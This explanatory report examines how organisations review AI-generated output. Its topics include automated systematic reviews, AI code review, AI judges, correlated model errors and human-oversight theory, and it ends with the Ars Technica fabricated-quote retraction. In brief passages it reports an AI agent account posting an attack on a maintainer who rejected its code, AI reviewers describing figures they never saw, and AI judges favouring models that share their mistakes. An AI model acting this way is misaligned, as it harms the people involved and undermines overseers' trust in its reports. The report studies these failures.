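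Errors can also accumulate. If each of ten stages is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right only 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). Lin and Yeh consider this too pessimistic because people correct some errors and the statistical stages run ordinary code. But they have no accuracy data for the whole pipeline, and they describe the human checkpoints as a way to build trust, not a proven improvement. They note that otto-SR, a rival system designed for full automation, has reproduced 12 reviews by Cochrane, the medical research organization. It identified 96.7 percent of the relevant studies in screening and extracted data with 93.1 percent accuracy, as judged by a language model.

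A more automated pipeline has been running since the summer of 2026. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, built it to track experiments on people working with generative AI, and it finds that such teams on average beat people alone but not the better of the two partners. The authors set the criteria and the analysis plan in advance and registered them publicly. AI agents do nearly everything else:

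1. A search agent collects every paper that cites, or is cited by, a paper already in the analysis.
2. A cleaning agent checks the title, authors and other details, and whether the paper is peer-reviewed.
3. A screening agent decides from the title and abstract whether the paper might qualify.
4. A further agent finds and reads the full text, makes the final decision and extracts the results.
5. A statistical model combines the results, and the website displays the new estimate.

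The cycle repeats on a schedule, and newly accepted papers become starting points for the next search. By 26 October 2026 the pipeline had collected 15,495 records. Of these, 2,403 passed screening and 420 passed the full reading, yielding 1,955 separate results. At two minutes per abstract, a person would have needed more than 500 hours for the screening alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues' own check was much smaller. After the first run, they reviewed 30 papers at each of three stages: screening, full reading and extraction. The screening sample was about one in 500 of the records screened. They call this a "sanity check" because they were auditing their own system and the samples were small. They also had an agent built on another company's model recheck 30 papers per stage. It agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the full-text decisions, and found no wrong means,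 standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted results. They don't report agreement figures for their own audit, though those would be more informative.

They acknowledge that the agents may still miss eligible studies, misunderstand an experiment's design or extract the wrong statistics, and that an early error affects every later stage. Models from different companies may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them does not prove accuracy. The authors call for larger, independent audits, particularly as the pipeline takes in new papers. A wrongly rejected study is the hardest error to notice because nothing on the website would look odd. To find one, someone would have to go through the roughly 15,000 rejected papers.

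### Fifty-two stories under one name

A research team that publishes its audit lets readers decide how far to trust the results. News readers often have only a byline to suggest that someone has checked the article. At Quartz, an American business news site, there is reason to doubt that the person named in the byline has done so.

In January 2025 Quartz was publishing AI-written stories under the name "Quartz Intelligence Newsroom". Gizmodo's *Quartz’s New AI Slop Is Regurgitated AI Slop* counted 20 in part of one day, and found that some of their sources were AI-generated too. The Canadian software company Redbrick bought Quartz later that year. By October 2026 nearly all of the site's daily reporting appeared under the name of one reporter, who seemed to be using AI heavily. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) found at least 52 articles by this reporter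 on 8 October alone, on subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity. Most of the site's AI-assisted content was rewritten from other sources.

Producing 52 articles in an eight-hour day leaves about nine minutes to choose each subject, produce the text and check it. Waugh estimates that the reporter produces 20,000 words a day, which take about an hour and a half to read at an ordinary pace. The reporter could well have read every article, but reviewing each one for ten minutes would have taken more than the whole day.

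None of this shows that the articles were wrong. An AI detector classified two of them as entirely AI-generated and a third as mostly AI-generated. But Hobson (2026), in *Quartz after the obituary*, points out that detectors cannot prove how an article was written and that volume is weak evidence about accuracy. The old byline was more informative, though, because readers could see from it that a machine had written the story.

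A byline can also be a promise to answer for mistakes. Ryan Merket signs every story on RuntimeWire, including those the system publishes automatically, and told Kahn that if one is wrong or unfair, "it is my problem to fix". This is reasonable as long as readers know that his byline does not mean he has read the story.

### When output doubles

The obvious worry about reading less is that quality will fall. Software companies have gone further than publishers in reading less of what they produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used one software company's records to follow 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed code changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month,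 up from 21.2 in early 2025.

Total volume tripled because the number of active developers also grew. The number of people reviewing changes grew by only half, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that at least one other person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share on which a human reviewer left a written comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

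Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The result supports the supervisors' position, because a company let people review much less of its code and saw no obvious damage.

But reversals are a narrow measure. A developer reverses a change only after somebody has noticed a fault, traced it to that change and decided that undoing the change is the best remedy. The measure therefore excludes undiscovered faults, system failures that someone repaired in another way, and code that works but will be hard to modify later. The researchers found no sign that developers followed AI-written changes with bug fixes unusually often, but they could not see whether a fix concerned the same part of the code. The share of changes that are reversed can also fall while the number of reversals rises. He and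 colleagues estimate that, at the usage levels of April 2026, AI raised the number of changes per developer by a factor of 1.8 and the number of reversals by a factor of 1.4.

For a publisher, the nearest equivalent of a reversal is a correction, but it is a worse measure. Broken software often crashes or fails a test, whereas a false sentence stays on the page until someone who knows better reads it and bothers to complain.

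Naito's notation shows how misleading such a figure can be. If V articles each have a probability p of containing an error, and reviewers catch a share d of the errors, they find V × p × d and miss V × p × (1 − d). The publisher with 2,000 articles has 40 errors a day. If reviewers catch half, they find 20 and miss 20. Now suppose output doubles and the hurried reviewers catch only a quarter. They find 20 of the 80 errors and miss 60. The number of errors found is unchanged and the number found per article has halved, so a manager watching these figures would conclude that the pipeline had improved, even though three times as many errors are reaching readers.

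Code review is declining too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes at 224 organizations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46 percent for the others. Some of the others may have involved undetected AI use, but reviewers also seem to be commenting less on code that people wrote themselves.

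He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, set targets for the depth of review as well as for output, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Kang suggests recording how long each review takes and how often the reviewer changes anything, which would quickly expose a reviewer who approves everything in a minute. Naito suggests regular tests with seeded errors, which are planted to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch. If the publisher's reviewers found eight out of ten planted errors in March and four out of ten in June, the publisher would know that its review had weakened, even if no reader had complained.

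## The case for letting AI systems do the reviewing

Even a well-designed sample leaves more than 1,700 of the publisher's 2,000 daily articles unread. AI reviewers could read every one cheaply, and with the same care at any hour. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) paid about 30 cents each to have a leading model review psychology papers. At that price, reviewing all 2,000 articles would cost $600 a day, and probably less because most are much shorter than a psychology paper.

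Advocates of AI review want people to write the standards and software to do the reading, much as Redazione Zero already does. The EU's AI Act does not count automated review as human review, but the advocates care more about how many errors a reviewer catches. They argue that software already catches more errors than people do on some tasks.

### Principles instead of labels

The idea of having AI systems do the reviewing comes from chatbot training. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers and label the better one, typically tens of thousands of times. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels about harm with an AI model's judgments, based on about ten principles written in plain English.

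Their method has two stages. First, a model answers a request meant to provoke a harmful reply, criticizes its answer against one principle, and rewrites it. In their example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi. The model first recommends an app, then criticizes that advice as an invasion of privacy, and finally advises the user not to do it. The researchers repeat this with other principles and train a model on the final versions. In the second stage, this model writes two answers to each request. An AI model picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices replace the human labels.

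Paid raters preferred the resulting chatbot to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness and judged the outcome. Bai and colleagues also wrote that for AI to supervise AI more generally, the supervisor's abilities have to keep up with those of the model it supervises, and it has to keep to the goals people gave it. They warned that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made.

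An AI system's success at reviewing answers in training does not automatically carry over to publishing. It can usually judge whether an answer is harmful from the answer and a principle alone, but it needs the minutes of the meeting to check whether a council really voted seven to two.

### Where software beat the people

Evidence from medicine is more useful to publishers because the task there is to read sources correctly. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared otto-SR, the rival to Lin and Yeh's pipeline, with graduate-level researchers.

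| Task | Material | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting relevant studies | 32,357 citations, 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Rejecting irrelevant studies | The same citations | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extracting data correctly | 4,495 data points, 7 reviews | 93.1% | 79.7% |

Over all 4,495 data points, these rates would mean about 310 wrong values from otto-SR and 910 from people. The people were not unusually careless, since *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites research suggesting that about 15 percent of the data items in systematic reviews contain errors, though most are minor, such as rounding mistakes. Software also did better than people in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*. On a test set of 800 abstracts, the best model found every relevant one, while the best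 human score was 77.5 percent. However, the set was balanced between relevant and irrelevant abstracts, and relevant ones are much rarer in a real search.

otto-SR reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the project's web page, estimates that this would have taken 12 years of conventional work. otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, although some of the additional studies may be newer than those reviews. Two results became statistically significant and one ceased to be significant.

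According to the web page, language models can "autonomously conduct and update systematic reviews with superhuman performance". The process described in the paper's abstract was less autonomous, because two people reviewed every discrepancy and checked the output before it went into the new calculations. Their checks probably mattered, because if otto-SR had wrongly accepted 2.1 percent of irrelevant citations, as it did in the first test, about 3,000 of the 146,276 citations would have got through, far more than the 114 that belonged.

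Such systems are also harder to score than the percentages suggest. Cao and colleagues measured screening against the decisions of the original reviews, but otto-SR's later work suggests that human review teams miss eligible studies. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* shows how much a score depends on the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4o found every study that human reviewers finally included in a regularly updated review. It found between 58 and 100 percent of the papers they had let through on title and abstract alone, depending on the update. Some of the papers it missed were ones the reviewers later excluded.

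Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues write in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* that most studies of language models in systematic reviews report good performance but rarely describe safeguards that outsiders can verify. One co-author, Christian Cao, is also the lead author of otto-SR. Cochrane has designed a trial, CESAR, that will compare several AI tools with a shared control group and add or drop tools as results come in. Tahmasebi and colleagues explain that review teams often abandon such tools because they don't know how well the tools work.

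### From verdict to action

An AI reviewer is usually an ordinary language model that is given a text to review, a standard to apply and, ideally, the sources. In Lin and Yeh's published screening prompt for their medical pipeline, the standard is a list of the patients, treatments, comparisons, outcomes and study designs that qualify. The model reads a title and abstract and returns "include", "exclude" or "uncertain", with a reason of one or two sentences and a confidence rating.

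Ordinary software then turns the answer into an action. At Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, a system called PinSieve looks for low-quality content among the items that cheaper models could not settle. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PINSIEVE*, describe how it converts the model's raw scores for "yes, low quality" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

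Items below the threshold pass automatically, and the rest go to a person. Engineers set the threshold based on how many bad items they will tolerate. PinSieve passes 42 percent of all items, twice as many as the system it replaced, and operating costs fell by 16 percent. It also passes an estimated 13 percent of bad items, slightly fewer than before.

A reviewer can send a text back for repair instead of passing or blocking it. To produce training material for PinSieve, Pinterest has one AI model write reasons for decisions people have already made and another mark each reason "keep", "repair" or "drop". Reasons marked "repair" return to the first model with comments. A publisher could treat articles the same way, but a repair loop ends when the reviewer stops objecting, and the writing model may end it by rewording a false claim instead of correcting it.

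Some automated reviewers judge a whole system at once. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) tested each new version of a marketing chatbot on a bank of questions and scored it on five measures, including speed, safety and how often answers cited a source when they should. The software approved a version that met all five targets, rejected one if any score fell below 70 percent of its target, and held the rest for an engineer. In 38 runs it rejected two versions, both because only half the answers that needed a citation had one. Without the citation measure, both would have passed. But that measure looks for signs of a citation and doesn't check whether the source supports the answer, so it would pass the misused citations that Wiki Education found on Wikipedia.

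### A hundred planted errors

To find out what AI reviewers catch, Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first batch was too easy to reveal differences between the models, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting something. In one paper, Litvak deleted the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 60, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42, and Reviewer3, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Another commercial tool, Refine.ink, caught 57 at about $50 a paper. Litvak ran these tests between March and June 2026 and notes that developers have since upgraded their models, so the ranking is less informative than the fact that all the systems missed the same seven errors.

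All seven were deletions. Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures, along with the details of whether they had registered their plans in advance. A careful reviewer would ask about both, because researchers who test many measures and report only the successful ones can make a chance result look like a real effect. News articles can have the same problem, since one that leaves out an accused official's denial may contain no false sentences.

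Litvak did not measure false alarms, which determine how much work remains for people. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and nobody knows how many were right. Suppose the publisher's AI reviewer catches 71 percent of the 40 faulty articles each day and wrongly flags one in ten of the 1,960 sound ones. It holds back 224 articles, of which 28 contain an error, and 12 faulty articles still go out. At 15 minutes each, checking the flagged articles takes 56 hours, a little more than ten reviewers can manage. This is a ninth of the time needed to read everything, and it catches more than two thirds of the errors, provided that people recognize the errors in the flagged articles. But if the reviewer wrongly flagged half the sound articles, people would have to read about a thousand a day.

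Models did much worse in a second test. For *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each error contradicted something else in the same paper. In one case, the speed-up was 2.5-fold in the abstract but still 2.25-fold in the results. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, caught 12.1 percent of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. When told to cross-check numbers and figures, they caught 22.2 percent.

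The AI reviews in Alharbi's study looked more thorough than they were. Half of those written without access to the papers' figures described the figures anyway. Giving the models the figures made them catch fewer errors and award higher scores. On average, human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers 3.4 out of ten, while the models gave them at least 7. Alharbi also had a model act as editor, reading the reviews and the paper before deciding. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6 percent of the time, no better than a rule that accepted every paper with an average score of six or more. A pipeline with several layers of AI review may therefore gain little from the upper layers.

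Alharbi's two models were already old by 2026, so 12 percent is a poor guide to how current models perform. The effect of adding a single instruction is more useful. An AI reviewer's catch rate depends on the model, the prompt and the type of error, so a publisher should test both its AI and human reviewers with seeded errors.

### Reading the reasons

A supervisor with no time to read the articles might read the AI reviewer's reasons instead. Gao and colleagues report that, in spot checks, 92.2 percent of the reasons Pinterest's model wrote counted as faithful to the evidence. Of the rest, 44 percent seemed to stem from mistakes in the human labels, and 39 percent were writing errors that another attempt could fix.

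If the publisher's reviewer did as well as Pinterest's model, about 156 of its 2,000 daily explanations would be unreliable. It would probably do worse, because it would be explaining its own decisions, while Pinterest's model was explaining decisions it had been given. The faults include "forced rationalization" and faithful descriptions followed by the wrong conclusion. Pinterest does not show anyone such explanations when PinSieve screens content; the deployed model returns only the score.

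### When people and AI disagree

Maiorano compared the release gate's verdicts with those of two people and an AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two people and the judge each accepted or rejected the same 60 chatbot answers without seeing the gate's decisions. The judge accepted an answer only if it addressed the question, invented nothing and behaved safely.

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

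κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The AI judge and the gate scored 0.13, and the two people scored 0.17 and 0.00 against the gate. The gate and the AI judge checked for different faults, which helps explain the low scores. The gate had rejected 16 answers for being too slow and four because the question had gone to the wrong part of the system, and neither fault is visible in the text. The AI judge rejected nine answers that the gate had accepted, for faults such as invented product features and sentences that broke off.

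The AI judge's kappa was 0.44 with one person and 0.15 with the other, while the two people's kappa with each other was 0.36. Maiorano's percentages imply that one person rejected 12 answers and the other six, with only four rejections in common. They also imply that the AI judge rejected 16, including eight of the first person's 12 and three of the second's six.

The AI judge was stricter than either person, and whether it agreed with humans depended on which person it was compared with. Sixty answers from one chatbot are too few to conclude much about AI judges in general, but they show that a publisher who checks an AI reviewer against one editor cannot assume that every disagreement is the software's mistake.

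### When writer and reviewer share a mistake

An AI reviewer is most likely to miss errors that come from flaws it shares with the model that wrote the text. If both learned the same false date in training, the reviewer will not catch the error. The risk is most obvious when a model checks its own work, as Grok does when it approves its own edits to Grokipedia. The usual remedy is to use a model from another developer as the reviewer.

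In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different the models are by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Across 71 models, the answers matched 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance when there are three wrong options. Across 349 models, on questions with more options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

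Models from the same company matched more often, but only by about two percentage points in the first set and seven in the second. The more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated models more accurate than itself. If a publisher uses a weak model as a reviewer to save money, that reviewer may therefore block correct sentences written by a stronger model.

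*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with free-text answers. Nine AI judges marked the answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's. The Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, with 51 percent correct to the small Qwen model's 41.

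Goel and colleagues measured how similar models are using a statistic related to Cohen's kappa that compares the probabilities two models give to each option. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers. They caution that their measure covers only multiple-choice questions and that they have not shown what causes the trend.

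Undetected errors can become less common even as a writing model and its reviewer make more similar mistakes. If the writing model errs on 10 percent of questions and the reviewer shares half of those errors, errors go undetected on 5 percent of questions. If a better writing model errs on 2 percent and the reviewer shares nine tenths of those errors, the reviewer misses a larger share of the errors, but undetected errors fall to 1.8 percent of questions.

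### Reviewers from several developers

Litvak's results seem to suggest the opposite. Running the same model three times revealed no additional errors, but combining the general-purpose models raised the total from 71 to 91, and adding the two commercial tools brought it to 93. Litvak concludes that the models are surprisingly uncorrelated in the errors they catch.

The two findings are compatible, partly because they answer different questions. Kim and colleagues asked whether two models that are both wrong are wrong in the same way. Litvak asked which errors each model notices, and one model may check the statistics while another spots a gap in the argument. The errors also had different origins. Litvak put them into papers by human authors, so they didn't come from a model having learned something false. In an automated pipeline, the errors come from a model that resembles the reviewers,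 so combining reviewers will probably help less than it did in Litvak's test.

Even Litvak's systems were far from independent. If their misses had been unrelated, multiplying the miss rates of the 11 ranked systems gives a chance of about one in 6,500 that all of them would miss a given error. Together they would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors, but all 11 missed the same seven.

The cost of such overlap is easy to calculate. If two reviewers each miss a share m of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

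m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

If each reviewer's miss rate, m, is 30 percent and their misses are uncorrelated, two reviewers together miss 9 percent of faulty articles, or between three and four of the publisher's 40 a day. With a correlation of 0.5, they miss 19.5 percent, or about eight, which is still fewer than the 12 a single reviewer would miss.

Using models from several developers mainly removes the quirks of any single model, including some of its leniency toward its own writing. It doesn't help when the source is wrong. Several models checking AP's Netflix story against its data feed would all have confirmed that the share price had fallen 71 percent. Adding reviewers also adds false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly flag a tenth of the sound articles, independently of one another, together they flag 27 percent, which would send more than 500 sound articles a day to people.

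A team can limit the human work by accepting AI verdicts only when they are unanimous. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* proposes that three models screen each paper and that a person decide whenever they differ. As with the double reading in Lin and Yeh's pipeline, this misses mistakes that all the models make. Several people would therefore screen 10 to 20 percent of the papers themselves, so that the team can measure the models' performance and stop using them if it is poor.

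For the publisher, that would mean reading 200 to 400 articles a day, or 50 to 100 hours of work, not counting the time needed to settle disagreements. A publisher would probably need a smaller sample once it knew its reviewers well, but it could not safely stop sampling. At Pinterest, people label the items that PinSieve sends them but only a sample of those it passes, so most of its misses go unnoticed. When Gao and colleagues retrained the model on its known errors and then let the lower-scoring half of the items through, it missed 72 percent of the bad ones, compared with 16 percent after retraining on a random selection.

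## The case for holding the institution responsible, not the reviewer

Even with AI reviewers, the publisher's staff would still read 200 or more articles a day and approve some that are wrong. When one of these harms somebody, Ben Green, an expert on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, would ask who decided to use the system and on what evidence, rather than which reviewer approved the article.

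### Green's argument

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee software that helps officials make decisions, such as whether to jail a defendant before trial. Green first argues that people cannot do the oversight these policies require. They follow bad advice from software, reject good advice, and are poor at telling them apart. Agencies also tend to adopt an algorithm because it outperforms their staff, then expect the same staff to correct it. Practice might help, but automation takes away the chance to practice, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns about people who oversee AI.

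Green also argues that requiring this oversight does harm because it makes a faulty system look safe. An agency that might have rejected an unreliable tool adopts it because an official will have the last word. If the tool then fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Green gives the example of Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man after face recognition software picked him out, and the police chief blamed poor detective work. The detectives may well have been careless, but they had not decided that the department should use the software.

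Green therefore wants the agency, before it starts, to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. If no evidence existed, the agency would have to test people and the algorithm together. The public would then review the plan, and the agency could go ahead only if the public approved.

The second claim is easy to miss, because a weak reviewer seems better than none. Suppose a publisher would release only 500 articles a day without review. If one article in fifty contains an error, ten faulty articles would reach readers. If the publisher then hires reviewers who catch half the errors, and feels safe enough to release 2,000 articles a day, readers get 20 faulty ones. That is twice as many as before, although each article is less likely to be wrong. If the publisher would have released all 2,000 anyway, the reviewers prevent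 20 errors a day and Green's objection is much weaker. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on what an institution would do if it could not point to a reviewer.

### From government decisions to published text

Green notes that much of the argument also applies outside government. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him about online platforms, where people who correct automated decisions are often "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to get through.

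The claim that people cannot do the job is weaker when the job is reviewing text. An official judging whether a defendant will commit another crime cannot look up the answer, but someone reviewing a report on a council vote can check the minutes. Reviewers lose that advantage if they lack access to the sources or time to read them. Only experiments can show how many errors reviewers catch in practice.

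The claim about false reassurance carries over better. Readers are likely to trust an article more if they know a person reviewed it. Review also helps a publisher avoid the labelling duty in the EU's AI Act. So a publisher can benefit from having reviewers even if they catch very little.

Green's remedy is the hardest part of the argument to apply to publishers. It is reasonable for residents to vote on whether their police may use face recognition, but requiring a public body to approve a newspaper's software would come uncomfortably close to licensing the press. Someone other than a public body would have to judge the publisher's case for using the software. The union at Politico came close to filling this role, since its contract gave it a say over certain AI tools. But a union represents its members, and neither subscribers nor the people named in Politico's reports had a say.

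A publisher could at least put its case in writing and show it to readers. For research summaries, it would explain what readers gain from them and then test its reviewers with seeded errors, at the pace the job would require. If one summary in fifty contained an error and reviewers caught half, about one published summary in a hundred would still contain one. The publisher would have to defend that figure before launch, while it could still easily drop the product.

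### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which people blame a human operator for a failure that the operator could do little to prevent. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant where part of a reactor core melted. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident, but had kept the reactor running.

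Less than two weeks later, a Los Angeles Times headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Even the presidential commission, which found problems throughout the plant's management and design, wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

Elish argues that this is more than scapegoating, because the system's design puts a person in position to take the blame. In 2015, Tesla proposed that drivers approve each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal. The click adds little control if the driver has stopped paying attention, but it creates a record that a person agreed. Much like that click, a sign-off from a reviewer who had 90 seconds to read an article adds little control but records that a person approved it.

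Operators do not always get the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the software. The machine's operators had seen no sign of a fault apart from patients' reports of pain. The public reports came nearly two years after the first overdose, so investigators had already traced the cause. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicized accident. What the operator could see also matters. At Three Mile Island, the operators knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

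A reviewer of text is very vulnerable to blame. A published false accusation can become news within hours, and everyone can tell that the reviewer had the sentence on screen. Once someone points out the error, it looks easy to catch, even if the reviewer read a thousand sentences that morning. Elish's evidence is a handful of famous accidents and how Americans talked about them, so it shows how the wrong person can be blamed, but not how often this happens.

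### When nobody seems to fit the blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes a different problem. We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argues that if the machine learns, neither can be responsible for its behavior, because neither can predict it, even in principle. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. Elish's cases suggest that people fill this gap by blaming whoever was closest to the machine.

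For an automated content pipeline, the responsibility gap is narrower than it looks. The publisher can predict that about 40 of tomorrow's 2,000 articles will be wrong, even though it can't predict which ones. If it knows this and keeps publishing, identifiable people have chosen to accept those errors. The unpredictability of a single article is a fair excuse for the reviewer who missed a mistake in it, but a poor one for the managers who set the volume, because they were never dealing with single articles. Giving up an automated system is also sometimes realistic, as Politico gave up two.

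Philosophers have since split the responsibility gap into several. One is a culpability gap, where an outcome is bad but nobody deserves blame for it. Another is a gap in active responsibility, where the people who build and run a system are not aware or motivated enough to prevent harm. Holding a publisher responsible after the fact formally closes the culpability gap, but it closes the gap in active responsibility only if somebody inside the publisher starts to act differently.

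### Designing for distrust

An institution that has to prove its oversight works needs a way to design it. One proposal, written while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, borrows from democratic theory. Democracies limit terms of office and divide powers because officials may be incompetent or self-interested, and these limits let citizens trust the government more. The proposal would treat the people who oversee AI with the same suspicion, since they may lack the skill or have reasons to be lenient, such as boredom, lack of time or, for an outside auditor, the hope of being hired again.

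Under a version of the proposal adapted to the publisher, the publisher would justify its oversight, ideally with tests of how well reviewers perform. It would rotate the outside auditors who check published articles, and no single body would have a monopoly on auditing. Several people would decide the most sensitive cases together. Anyone harmed by an article could appeal to someone other than the reviewer who passed it. The publisher would also disclose whether its human review was real and how well it worked.

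These safeguards can conflict, since auditors who rotate out take their experience with them. Group decisions also take more time. If three reviewers each judge an article correctly 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them is right about 90 percent of the time. But using three reviewers on the publisher's 150 riskiest articles would raise the time spent reviewing those articles from 50 hours a day to 150. The reviewers' mistakes also won't be independent if they all rely on the same misleading source. The proposal is mainly about public bodies, and it is theoretical and has not been tested in a trial.

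Still, it goes further than the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to make overseers aware of automation bias. A reviewer who knows about the bias may still have too little time to resist it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how the system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias.

### The invented quotations at Ars Technica

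On 13 February 2026, the American technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain widely used software. Shambaugh had rejected code from an account that appeared to be an AI agent, and the account then posted an attack on him. The story quoted Shambaugh's blog as saying that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace", but 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the blog contains no such sentence. The story was online from 2:40 to 4:22 that afternoon, according to the retraction notice reproduced in MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry*.

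One of its two authors, the senior AI reporter Benj Edwards, explained what happened in a statement, which Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* prints in full. Edwards had COVID and was working from bed with a fever. He tried an AI tool meant to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's post, but it refused because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with paraphrases that he mistook for quotations and did not check against the post. His co-author, Kyle Orland, trusted that the quotations were accurate.

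Ars Technica had a written policy that banned AI-generated material unless it was labelled and used for demonstration. The site's *Editor's Note* (2026), by editor-in-chief Ken Fisher, said the rule was "not optional" and the case appeared to be isolated. But the rule could not stop a reporter who did not realize he was breaking it. The post was only a couple of pages long, so a second person comparing the quotations with it would have found the problem in minutes. Fisher did not say in the note whether any editor had made that comparison.

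Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month. The site announced that it had taken "appropriate internal steps" and would publish a guide to its use of AI.

Edwards does not fit Elish's description well. He had a great deal of control, since he chose the tools and could have copied the words from the page. Few reporters knew more about chatbots' tendency to make things up. But he was sick and short of time, and he wrote that he should have taken a sick day. Management controlled the deadlines and decided whether anyone else checked quotations. Techdirt's *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes* (2026) blames media owners in general for overloading journalists and cutting editors, but offers no evidence about staffing at Ars Technica.

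The institution did accept some of the blame. Fisher apologized to readers and to Shambaugh without naming anyone on the staff, although Aftermath read the emphasis on clear rules as implicitly blaming the two authors. The only known dismissal was the reporter's, which may have been deserved but would not by itself prevent another reporter working with a fever from making the same mistake.

### Overloaded experts in Wellington

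The reviewers described in Tate and Yang's *'Like drinking from a firehose'* had far less control. The paper draws on an industry panel that the two Victoria University of Wellington researchers held for business students, and on conversations with organizations. It is not a formal interview study, so it cannot show how common the problem is, but it describes the job from the inside.

In these organizations, people who are good at prompting produce proposals and reports on subjects they may know little about. A plausible 50-page report takes them 15 to 30 minutes. It then goes to an expert for a "sanity check", and the expert spends hours correcting and rewriting it before final approval. The writer's share of the work on a document has fallen from about 80 percent to less than 20, and reviewers do the rest.

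Under the old split, one reviewer could keep up with four writers, but under the new one each writer needs four reviewers. A team that kept its four writers writing full time would therefore need 16 reviewers instead of one. The managers in this account, however, were planning to employ fewer people. A senior manager at a multinational told Tate and Yang that the goal was to cut the engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months.

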